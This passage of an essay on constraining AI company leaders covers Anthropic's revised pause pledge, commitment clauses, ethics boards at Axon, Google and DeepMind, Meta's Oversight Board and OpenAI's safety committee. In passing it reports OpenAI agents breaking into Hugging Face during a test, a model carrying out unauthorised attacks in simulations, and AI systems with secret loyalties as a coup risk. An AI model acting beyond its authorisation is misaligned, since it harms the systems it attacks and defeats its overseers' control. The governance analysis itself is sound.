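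In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge, giving several reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed quick tests of biological knowledge while slower studies could not settle whether they were dangerous. Governments had done less than it had hoped. Some of the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and the research organisation RAND had called the strictest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

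In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky wrote that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because declaring that one had would have forced a damaging pause. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he thought the pledge was distorting its judgement of risk. He also warned that rigid promises can commit a company to measures that turn out not to help safety.

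Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model that could dramatically speed up AI research in two situations: when Anthropic has a clear lead, or when every close competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It also publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, though it says the goals are not hard commitments.

Critics replied that other people had relied on the old promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thanked Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its word, but argued that it should still lose trust. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but he still wants people to hold the company to account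 for breaking its promise. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Williams and Freund took a milder view. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that it would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

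Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would do more harm than good. But any pledge to pause had to withstand competition, and the company itself decided that this pressure justified a change. Under the policy, the chief executive and a senior member of staff propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting Anthropic's trust, whose trustees cannot veto them. Karnofsky's account of the pressure supports using an outside judge as much as it supports a looser promise, because someone who loses nothing by a pause can look at the test results more calmly.

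Anthropic moved a little in that direction afterwards. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as of July 2026, an April revision let the trustees request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety could catch up. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The pause is a point in favour of Karnofsky's flexible approach, but a company that pauses voluntarily can also resume when it likes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

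### Drafting the commitment

The leader should begin by listing the conduct he fears in plain words, including things that embarrass him. For the extreme cases, he can borrow from the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Anthropic sees a similar danger and recommends industry-wide controls to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on using a company's most advanced models.

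Each fear then needs a trigger that an outsider can observe. "Abuse of power" is a poor trigger because people will argue for months about whether it has happened. The thresholds and periods below are only examples.

| Conduct the leader fears | Trigger an outsider can observe |
|---|---|
| Misleading the directors about safety | A test record contradicts what he or his staff told the board |
| Punishing critics | Someone who raised a safety concern loses a job, pay or access within a year |
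| Releasing a model over a serious objection | The release goes ahead before the testers' signed report reaches the board |
| Building secret loyalty into a model | Someone changes a model's training or instructions without leaving a record that auditors can read |
| Keeping the strongest system for himself | He or a small group uses a model for 30 days without telling the outside reviewers that it exists |
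| Weakening the check | He proposes to cut the reviewers' budget, access or powers |

None of these triggers proves wrongdoing, since a company may dismiss a critic for theft and a test record may contain a mistake. It is therefore better for a trigger to start an inquiry automatically than a punishment, which also reduces the temptation to argue that nothing has happened. Even carefully written triggers need revision. Anthropic changed its threshold for AI that automates research in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

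The commitment should name the judge, or at least specify who chooses the judge, because a leader who fills the post after a complaint will look for a friend. It should also fix the consequence in advance. If it specifies only that the board will take "appropriate action", people will argue about what the leader deserves when he is angriest and his allies are most active.

The leader also has to hand over the power when he signs. If he only promises to create a review body next year, he may no longer be willing to do it by then. On the day he signs, he can appoint the judge, pay several years of fees into a separate account and give the judge access to the records. Giving up this money and control is also evidence of his good intentions, because a leader without them would be less willing to do it.

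Lastly, the document should state how it can be changed. A commitment that the leader can alter alone does not bind the leader, but one that nobody can alter may force the leader to carry out a mistake, as happened to Darius when he could not revoke the decree that condemned Daniel. A sensible rule makes the commitment easy to strengthen and slow to weaken, and requires the consent of someone who gains nothing from the change.

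### A sample clause and its repair

A leader's first draft might read as follows.

> If the chief executive seriously misleads the board about the safety of a model, the board will appoint an independent reviewer. The chief executive will step aside while the reviewer investigates.

A determined leader could evade this commitment without violating its wording. He has a deputy brief the board, so that he has told it nothing himself. If someone finds the missing test result, he says the error was not serious, and the directors, several of whom he chose, agree. If they do appoint a reviewer, they pick a consultant who hopes for more work from the company. He then steps aside for a month, giving up his office but keeping his votes and still calling the head of research. If these tactics fail, he asks the board to amend the clause.

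A repaired version closes those routes one at a time.

> This clause applies when a test record contradicts what the chief executive, or anyone who reports to him, has told the board about a model's safety. It also applies when a test result above the board's danger level does not reach the directors within five days. The reviewer is the person named in the schedule, who took up the post on the day of signing and chooses any successor. The chief executive cannot pay, instruct or dismiss the reviewer. Anyone may send the reviewer evidence. The reviewer decides within 14 days whether the clause applies, and the company does not release the model until then. If the reviewer finds that the chief executive knew of the error or omission, or took steps to avoid knowing, then for 90 days the chief executive may not approve releases, direct or dismiss staff, use unreleased models or vote his shares.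 The board must meet within that time to decide whether to dismiss him. A change that weakens this clause needs the reviewer's written consent and takes effect after one year, while one that strengthens it takes effect at once.

The first paragraph covers silence and deputies, and it leaves out the word "seriously". The fourth protects a leader whose staff made an honest mistake without his knowledge, since he loses his powers only if he knew or chose not to know. Because of the delay in the fifth, a leader who wants to escape the clause has to live under it for another year, but one with a good reason to change it can still do so if he persuades the reviewer.

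This version has its own weaknesses. A rival within the company could submit false evidence to delay a release, and 14 days matter in a close race. A reviewer who chooses his own successor is accountable to nobody, so a careful draft would let some other outside body remove him for misconduct. The founder could also move the project to a new company that never signed, or use a voting majority to replace the directors, unless the clause has legal protection that he can't override. The clause also wouldn't have helped if nobody had kept the test record.

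## Setting up an advisory ethics board

A leader will usually find an advisory ethics board easier to accept than the clause above, because he can ignore its advice and keeps all his powers. The best-known attempts went badly. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lost most of its board in a day. Google closed its council before it met, and the AI laboratory DeepMind spent years asking its owner for an independent board.

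### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. They focus mainly on the risks of AI models. A board meant to check a leader often has to be designed differently, because the leader may set it up, pay for it and control what information it gets.

An ethics board can advise the company's directors, oversee the release of models and research, help to assess particular risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. Helping with risk assessments does little to restrain a leader, and other teams may do their own assessments less carefully if they expect the board to catch mistakes. Advising the directors does more, since they can dismiss the leader, but the ethics board must be able to write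 to them without going through the leader's office. It also helps if the ethics board, not the leader, interprets the company's principles.

An employee with evidence against the leader may have nobody inside the company to take it to except the ethics board. She can show confidential test results to board members more safely than to a journalist, because they already owe the company confidentiality. But if one of them passes her name to the leader, she may lose her job. Schuett and colleagues find it very promising for a board to take such reports, but they warn that doing so could easily make things worse.

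The main legal choice is whether the board should be a group of employees or a separate organisation working under contract. Employees hear more, but the leader controls their careers, so a separate organisation is better. If the company hires each outside member directly, the leader can dismiss troublesome members one at a time. If it contracts with a nonprofit that hires them, he can remove them only by ending the whole arrangement, which more people would notice. The nonprofit could also serve several companies, so that no single leader provides all its income. A few members can sit in on research or directors' meetings to hear more of what goes on.

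The leader should not choose the members, especially the first ones, because they often choose their successors. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee appoint the first members, and they would not let anyone remove a member over the substance of a decision. They see advantages in both large and small boards. Discussion is easier in a small board, but a member with a conflict of interest has more influence there, with one vote in five, for example, instead of one in twenty. Senior members may be worth recruiting, because a board that cannot give orders depends on people taking its members seriously. Celebrities are a more doubtful choice, since the company may want them mainly for publicity.

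Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues compare have roughly 10 to 20 members. Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics had 20. The table lists three boards made up of outsiders, including Meta's Oversight Board, which decides what may stay on Facebook and Instagram.

| Board | Members | Meetings | Pay for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | One a year and special meetings, with part-time work on cases | A six-figure salary, according to press reports |
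| Google's 2019 council | 8 | Four planned, none held | None announced |
| Axon's first board | 11 in 2019 | Two a year, with contact in between | $5,000 a year and $5,000 per meeting |

A board that watches a leader has to be able to meet within days, whether or not he wants it to, because he can do a great deal in six months. Two meetings a year may be enough for a board that only reviews a few products.

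Voting rules can also favour the leader. If seven members of a ten-member board attend a meeting, four votes will pass a motion that needs a majority of those present. A motion that needs a majority of all members takes six votes, so two of the leader's allies at the meeting can defeat it. High thresholds make sense for a body that can stop a product, because a mistake is expensive. An advisory board can use low ones, since the worst it can do is give bad advice that the leader then rejects. It could let any two members call a meeting and any three publish an opinion.

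Existing boards have budgets ranging from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars. Meta's board had $20 million a year, and the company paid several years' funding into a trust in advance, which made it harder to threaten to withhold the next year's money. Good information is harder to get than money. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company may withhold facts, delay them or hide them in a long document, while a whistleblower's account may be too negative. A board therefore needs several sources, and enough money to hire its own expert when those sources disagree.

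### Axon's board and the Taser drones

Axon set up its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in 2018 to guide and advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products", according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon chose the first members, and later members joined at the suggestion of existing ones. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined. About 40 civil rights groups wrote to the new board that no safeguards could make some products ethical, especially live face recognition on body cameras.

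The board was carefully designed in several respects. Axon made written commitments to it, including to discuss any ethically risky product with the board before launch. Employees could take concerns to a designated board member or to an Axon manager outside the AI team's chain of command. Members received up to $15,000 a year plus travel costs, though some refused the money or gave it to charity. The Policing Project, a nonprofit centre at New York University's law school, ran the board's meetings with $20,000 from Axon. Axon disclosed so much, as it had promised, that its presentations took up much of the early meetings and left little time for discussion.

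The board had some influence. In June 2019 it advised Axon to keep face recognition off body cameras because the technology was unreliable and performed unequally across races and genders. Axon agreed the same day, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). Axon gave up little at the time, since it had told the board that none of its staff were working on such a product. Fleet 3, a camera system for police cars that reads number plates, is a better example of the board's influence. Axon intended to sell it and still accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

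In the spring of 2022, the members of Axon's ethics board considered a small trial in which police would use a drone armed with a Taser where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. They voted 8–4 against it. They also specified the controls they would want if Axon went ahead anyway, and were starting to write a public report.

On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. The ethics board's members knew shortly beforehand that an announcement was coming. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, said he had "begged" Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, not to go public without consulting its members, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Nine members resigned on 6 June.

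Accounts of the board's size differ. Schuett and colleagues write that nine of eleven members resigned, Fortune (2022) and The Markup give a total of twelve, and Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives thirteen. The board had eleven members in 2019, but it must have had at least twelve in 2022 because the vote was 8–4. Twelve is the most likely figure, but thirteen is possible if one member did not vote. Only eight members voted against the small trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not opposed it. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine objected to the surveillance, the haste, and Axon's failure to consult them.

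Axon halted its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned. Smith had defended the announcement as a contribution to public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). By September 2023, Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

Of the four requirements, this board most plainly lacked power. Its members were willing to object and knew about the plan in time to plead against it, but they could not make Smith wait. Axon had also promised only to consult them before "launching" a product, so Smith could say that he had merely announced an idea. "Before any public statement" would have been better wording. The board also did not survive in a useful form. Axon replaced it with the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products.

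### Google's council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was much shorter-lived. Its launch post, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), named eight members who would consider questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The post gave them no power over any decision and did not say that anyone at Google had to respond to their advice.

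The trouble started with the council's membership, which included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April, employees published an open letter demanding her removal over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views, according to Kowitt's *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (2019). Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, had already publicly declined his seat. Other members came under pressure to justify staying, according to AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019). On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google closed the council with a note at the top of the original announcement.

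The council didn't survive long enough for anyone to test whether it would learn of misconduct or object to it. Its members had no protection, since Google could end the project with an online announcement. Google could fairly argue that a council advising on public questions needed both conservatives and liberals, but it chose all eight members itself, and people who distrusted its choice could object only by campaigning against the council. A committee of outsiders with time to consult staff might have chosen members that more of the staff could accept, or at least learned of the objections before the launch.

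Google's employees were a stronger check on its leaders than its advisory ethics council was. The employees had no formal power over appointments to the council, but a few days of public protest led Google to cancel it.

### DeepMind's search for independence

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it, sold it to Google in 2014 and wanted a check mainly on Google. According to an interview in Executive Functions' *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, the conditions of the sale included a ban on using DeepMind's AI for military purposes and an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership.

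The fullest account of what followed is in Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026). According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for over thirty hours but also drew on critics such as Mustafa Suleyman, an estranged co-founder. Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended an early meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. A passage quoted in a LessWrong *Book review* describes Hassabis's anger at the two men. He felt betrayed because they had heard DeepMind's plans and then used them against him by backing a rival, OpenAI.

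From 2016 to 2019, Hassabis pressed Google's leaders for an independent safety board in a secret campaign called Project Mario, but he did not succeed. In May 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving his laboratory more autonomy. The laboratory's founders had suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's. An ethics board of mostly senior Google executives was to oversee its work. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its published principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new version.

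The check Hassabis wanted never had power or protection of its own, because Google decided whether it would exist. He probably had the most influence over Google before he sold it the laboratory. If the sale contract had named the committee's members, funded them and set out their powers, Google would have had to break an agreement to remove the committee. But five years later he was still asking for an independent body, as the head of a subsidiary.

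The meeting at SpaceX also shows a danger in choosing members for their eminence. A board needs confidential information, and a member with a competing project can use it to benefit that project. Once that has happened, a leader can justify telling the next board less. Members should therefore have no stake in a rival and agree not to join or fund one for a few years after leaving the board.

### Ethics washing and capture

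Many critics regard such boards as ethics washing, which earns a company credit but changes nothing. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner argued that companies offer ethics as an alternative to law and choose whichever principles suit them. He proposed judging a company's ethics process by whether outsiders take part early and regularly, whether an independent body oversees it, and whether the company explains its decisions and says what happens when its ethical commitments conflict with the law.

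Google's council would have done poorly on these tests. Axon's board did better, since it published its reasoning and often saw products early. Its record also partly answers Wagner's main complaint, that companies use ethics boards to avoid regulation. In October 2019, after Axon had announced plans to sell number-plate readers, the board called for regulation of the whole industry, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*.

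In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti accepts that companies misuse ethics but argues that some critics wrongly treat all moral philosophy as corporate publicity. She sees moral argument as a way to question any practice, including a company's decision to regulate itself. If she is right, an ethics board should be free to conclude that the company should not have the power it is asking for advice about. Neither Axon's nor Google's board had an explicit remit to judge the leader, and a board that discusses only products may never consider whether the company should have that power.

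Capture is a slower process, in which a checking body comes to serve the people it is meant to check. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd describe something close to it in *Owning Ethics* (2019), based on interviews with people responsible for ethics inside Silicon Valley companies. These employees had to work within three common beliefs: that talented engineers are the right people to solve ethical problems, that the solutions will be technical, and that the market limits what a company can do. Because objections that didn't fit those beliefs were hard to make at work, the employees could easily end up reproducing the habits they had been hired to change, even without being bribed.

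Outside board members are less exposed to this, but they aren't immune. Axon's chief executive and staff attended the board's meetings and joined in the discussions. In its 2019 report, the board wrote warmly about Axon and said the company had never refused a request for information. Friendly relations apparently didn't stop the members from objecting, since they rejected face recognition in the same report, and three years later most of the board voted against the drone trial. A sceptic could still read the report's warmth as an early symptom of capture, and nobody knows what objections the members never thought to raise.

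A few precautions would reduce the risk. Members can serve a single fixed term, so that none of them has to please the leader to stay on. They can hold part of each meeting without him or his staff. They can also publish a running list of their recommendations, what the company did about each one, and what it gave up by agreeing. If the company never gives anything up by following the board's advice, the board may be helping with ethics washing without knowing it.

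### Publicity and resignation

Advice can still constrain a leader if other people hear about it. Schuett and colleagues mention several ways this might work. A board can publish its opinion and cause a public outcry, its members can resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can put pressure on the company. In each case the board makes a credible accusation, and people with more power act on it.

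Axon is the best evidence that resignation can work, since the company stopped the drone project within days. But Axon faced a good deal of public criticism anyway and might have stopped without the resignations. Axon also later bought a military drone maker, which suggests that it was still interested in drones.

The members could speak so freely partly because Smith had already announced the plan. Their confidentiality agreements let them discuss a technology once it was public, but not while it was in development, and never if Axon abandoned it. If Smith had built the drones quietly, the members could have resigned but not said why. A better agreement would keep technical details secret but always let a departing member say publicly that the leader had ignored a serious objection, and tell the directors what the objection was.

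Members can use resignation as a sanction only once. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. A member who has resigned can complain only from outside. The nine members who resigned from Axon's board lost their early view of its products, and the Policing Project stopped running the board's meetings. Resignations also tend to remove the people most willing to object, which may please a leader who wants a quieter board.

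An ethics board benefits from having steps short of resignation. The members might send the leader a written objection with a deadline, then take it to the directors, then publish it, and resign together only if all of that fails. Agreeing on this sequence in advance makes the threat of resignation more believable. It also spares each member from deciding alone whether a particular insult to the board was bad enough to resign over.

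A board member's public resignation is weakest as a sanction against a leader who doesn't mind bad publicity. It also depends on timing, because a resignation the day after a dangerous model's release may embarrass him, but by then people outside the company can use the model.

### When and how the leader should answer

The board can do more if it hears from the leader before he has made up his mind. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments on how people think when they expect to have to justify themselves to others. This expectation doesn't always improve their thinking. People who know what their audience believes tend to move toward that view, and those who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they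 must answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, and care more about how they reached the decision than about a particular result.

One of these experiments, by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989), asked students about disputed political questions. Students who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position considered more sides of the question when they didn't know their audience's views. Those who had already taken a position wrote more defensively. Smith's conduct in 2022 fits this pattern, since he defended the drone plan in interviews after announcing it, although he changed course within days. Axon's board had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 for a practical reason: changes to a product become too expensive once the company has designed it.

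The review also found that people who expect others to judge only their results can become more attached to a failing plan, because admitting failure would count against them. Judging how they decided tends to reduce this. In a later study, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock, assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. But forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, although the second group was better at sharing useful knowledge. Combining the two kinds of accountability kept some of both advantages.

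None of these studies tested a chief executive facing an ethics board. Lerner and Tetlock also warn that accountability can make people give more weight to irrelevant details, and that it mainly corrects errors caused by lazy thinking. A leader who lies to his directors isn't making that kind of error. He will also know his board's views after a meeting or two, so the most favourable condition, an audience whose views are unknown, won't last. It would help to give each question to a few members without telling him in advance which ones.

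The research supports a fairly definite routine. Suppose a leader is considering whether to release a model over the objections of two testers. Three weeks before the decision, he sends the board a short account of the options, the strongest evidence against the one he prefers, and the names of the people who disagree with him. The members speak to those people without him, since his summary may leave something out. They don't tell him their views until he has written down his. He then has to answer their advice in writing before he announces his decision.

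A year later, the board compares what he predicted with what happened. It asks whether he told the directors about the testers' objections and whether the testers still have their jobs. A good result should not excuse him for hiding the objections, because a reckless release can turn out harmless by luck. The board should also show some patience over a bad result if he looked honestly at the evidence and told everyone what he knew. If he rejects the board's advice, its members have his reasons in writing, which helps them judge whether to resign and makes it harder for him to change his story if they do.

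## Giving an outside body a veto over particular decisions

A veto would let an advisory board stop the leader, which it cannot do just by having his reasons in writing. Suppose a founder plans to release an unsafe model on Friday. Advisers can write to him on Thursday, but he can ignore them, and directors may not manage to dismiss him until Monday. Someone with a veto can hold the model back until then.

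A body that can veto a release can refuse it until the leader hires more testers or tells the directors about a failed test. It can't order him to do either, but if he badly wants the release, the veto gives it some influence over his other decisions.

### What a veto has to specify

The first step is to list the decisions the veto covers. If the list says "the release of a new model", the leader could avoid the veto by offering the model to 500 selected customers and calling it a preview, or by updating an old model in small steps until it can do everything the new one can. It is safer to describe what happens, such as any use of the model by people outside the company, than to rely on the company's name for it. That wording still leaves out use within the company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a test, so a veto over public releases would not have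 applied to them.

People other than the leader also have to be able to bring cases, because he will leave out the ones he expects to lose. When Caputo examined OpenAI's procedures in 2024, a safety concern had to pass from the team that tested models to an internal advisory group, and from there to management and the board. The advisory group could decide that a risk was not a real problem and recommend doing nothing. The board could overrule management, but it might never hear of the concern. Caputo suggested that the board should confirm the group's members, protect them from dismissal and pay for their work from a separate fund. A simpler addition is to let the body with the veto open a case itself when any employee reports a concern.

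If a committee has 14 days to object and its silence counts as consent, a leader can leave it too little time to review a decision. He can send 2,000 pages on the first day and answer the committee's questions on the thirteenth. If silence counts as refusal, he has a reason to send a short, clear file early. But an understaffed committee can then block a harmless model by not reviewing it, and wrongful vetoes also do harm. One compromise is to treat silence as refusal for a fixed period, which starts only when the committee has the test results it asked for. The committee can extend the period once if it gives written reasons.

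Because the body can be wrong, someone may need the power to override it. If the leader can override it in an emergency, he will be tempted to claim that there is one. If directors he chose can override it by a simple majority, the veto is little more than advice. The power is safer with people who did not propose the decision, and they should have to publish their reasons and wait several days before an override takes effect. The delay gives the body time to go to a court, a regulator or the press.

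### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given an outside body a veto governed by unusually detailed public rules. Its Oversight Board began work in 2020, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, and can overrule the company on whether a post stays up. The board might restrain Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. The trust controls a separate company, which, rather than Meta, employs the staff and signs contracts with the Board's members. Under the Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta appoints the trustees, who approve the budget and formally appoint members whom the Board has selected. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Meta cannot change the charter unless a majority of the trustees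 and a majority of the Board agree.

Meta cannot take back money it has paid into the trust, but it decides how much to pay next. The Board's members can still rule against Meta, but they know that the Board's future funding depends on it. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Paolo Carozza described the additional $13 million as a top-up that would secure the Board's work through 2028. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the Board's funding, might stop paying after 2028 and was referring fewer cases.

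A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Oversight Board to review a decision about a post. Meta can also refer cases it considers significant and difficult, and the Board chooses which cases to take. Under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), the Board has up to 90 days to select a case and then aims to decide it within another 90. Meta must carry out the ruling within seven days unless doing so could break the law. The process can take about six months, and Meta's decision stands in the meantime. The Board must decide an urgent case within 30 days, but it can use this faster procedure only if Meta requests it or consents. Meta may also withhold information it considers unnecessary for the decision.

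A ruling by the Oversight Board binds Meta on one post. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it judges for itself whether it has the technical capacity to act on them. Sometimes the Board can get a mistake corrected just by selecting a case. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes a shorter kind of decision for cases in which Meta reverses itself after the Board selects them.

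The Board can add recommendations about Meta's wider policies, which Meta must answer within 60 days but need not follow. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and classes 74% of them as implemented, in progress or work that Meta said it already did. Meta had answered 326 by the end of 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them.

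Both percentages are generous because they count feasibility assessments, which may come to nothing. A more detailed list from Meta covers 89 recommendations it was tracking in the second half of 2025. Meta had completed 21, was working on 49, had classed 17 as long-term and planned no further updates on two. The list probably omits many recommendations that Meta finished in earlier years, so it understates the Board's total influence.

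### What the Board could have stopped Zuckerberg from doing

In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's work with outside fact-checkers in the United States and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Meta didn't consult the Oversight Board first, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. The Board had no power to delay the change. In April it criticised Meta for acting "hastily", CNA reports.

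Meta did ask the Oversight Board for advice about expanding Community Notes, its replacement for American fact-checking, to other countries. Users write short additions to misleading posts, and Meta shows a note when contributors who usually disagree both find it helpful. In *Community Notes PAO*, Meta more or less took the expansion for granted, asking which factors to consider when deciding whether to leave a country out and how to weigh them. The Board answered in March 2026 with warnings about repressive countries, elections and conflicts, but it did not assess the end of American fact-checking, according to MLex's *Meta warned that community notes may fall short in tackling misinformation* (2026).

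In June, Meta said it would partly follow the Board's recommendation. By September it had begun testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. The International Fact-Checking Network accused Meta of disregarding the Board's advice, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. In Meta's defence, ordinary users could not see the notes during the tests, and it had not yet changed its fact-checking in those countries.

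The table sets out what the Board could do about several things Zuckerberg might try.

| What Zuckerberg might do | What the Board could do |
|---|---|
| Have a critic's Facebook post removed | Order Meta to restore it, perhaps six months later |
| Have the same message removed from WhatsApp | Nothing, because WhatsApp is outside its remit |
| Rewrite the rule that protected the post | Criticise the new rule and recommend another |
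| End fact-checking in a country | Advise against it |
| Release an unsafe AI model | Rule only on what users then post |
| Stop funding the Board when the money runs out | Ask for more |

So the Board could have stopped him from silencing one person in one post, if that person appealed and the Board took the case. Even then, it judges posts by Meta's own policies and values, which Meta can change. But the charter also tells the Board to pay particular attention to human rights norms on free expression, which gives it some basis for its decisions beyond Meta's own rules.

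Six months is also too long in an election. In October 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for its handling of an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, before the midterm elections. They also objected to restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was standing for re-election. They treated both as errors by Meta, not as orders from Zuckerberg. Under the 2025 bylaws, appeals over profiles and advertisements were still only planned, although Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the Board had agreed for the first time to review Meta's approach to disabling accounts. The co-chairs added that Meta still had no public measures of how well it protects elections, which the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election.

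### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a four-person committee that can halt the release of OpenAI's AI systems if it finds them unsafe, a far more important decision than whether to restore a post. The chair, Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other three members also sit on OpenAI's board, and one of them is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command. Altman left the committee in 2024, which made it look more independent of him.

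Kolter described the committee's power more modestly. He told O'Brien that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and in his testimony in May 2026 he again spoke of formal requests. Unless management has to grant these requests, the committee is giving advice rather than exercising a veto. The best evidence of which it is doing would be a case in which it and management disagreed, but in 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

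In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure. The California agreement included the rule that the mission comes before stockholders' interests on safety and security. It also gave Kolter "full observation rights", which let him attend every meeting of the company's board, but not vote, and see the information the board receives about AI safety decisions. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers that the committee already had.

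OpenAI's promises still strengthen the committee, because the company has now made them to two state officials who can object if it breaks them. Kolter's right to observe is less useful if management keeps the company's directors poorly informed, since he then sees the same poor information. Calvin, the lawyer at Encode, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. The committee's own staff could question the testers directly, but nearly a year later Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that it had any.

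### Who decided on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral".

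Neither report mentions the committee, so neither shows whether it or management made the decision. Management may have acted alone, the committee may have asked for a delay, or management may have held the model back because it expected the committee to refuse. A respected veto could often work in this last way without outsiders noticing.

The same reports don't show who approved GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI did release. The UK's AI Security Institute published tests of Astra on the day OpenAI announced its decision on the newer model. Jackson reports that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. It would help to know whether the committee saw similar results before Astra's release and what it said about them.

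Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but argues that no private company should be making it, because a company that delays a model can lose customers to its rivals. A committee made up mostly of the company's own directors only partly answers that objection. OpenAI could at least publish whether the committee reviewed each major model and whether it approved, delayed or refused the release. Outsiders could then distinguish the committee's decisions from management's without learning any technical secrets.

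### Narrow veto or broad advice

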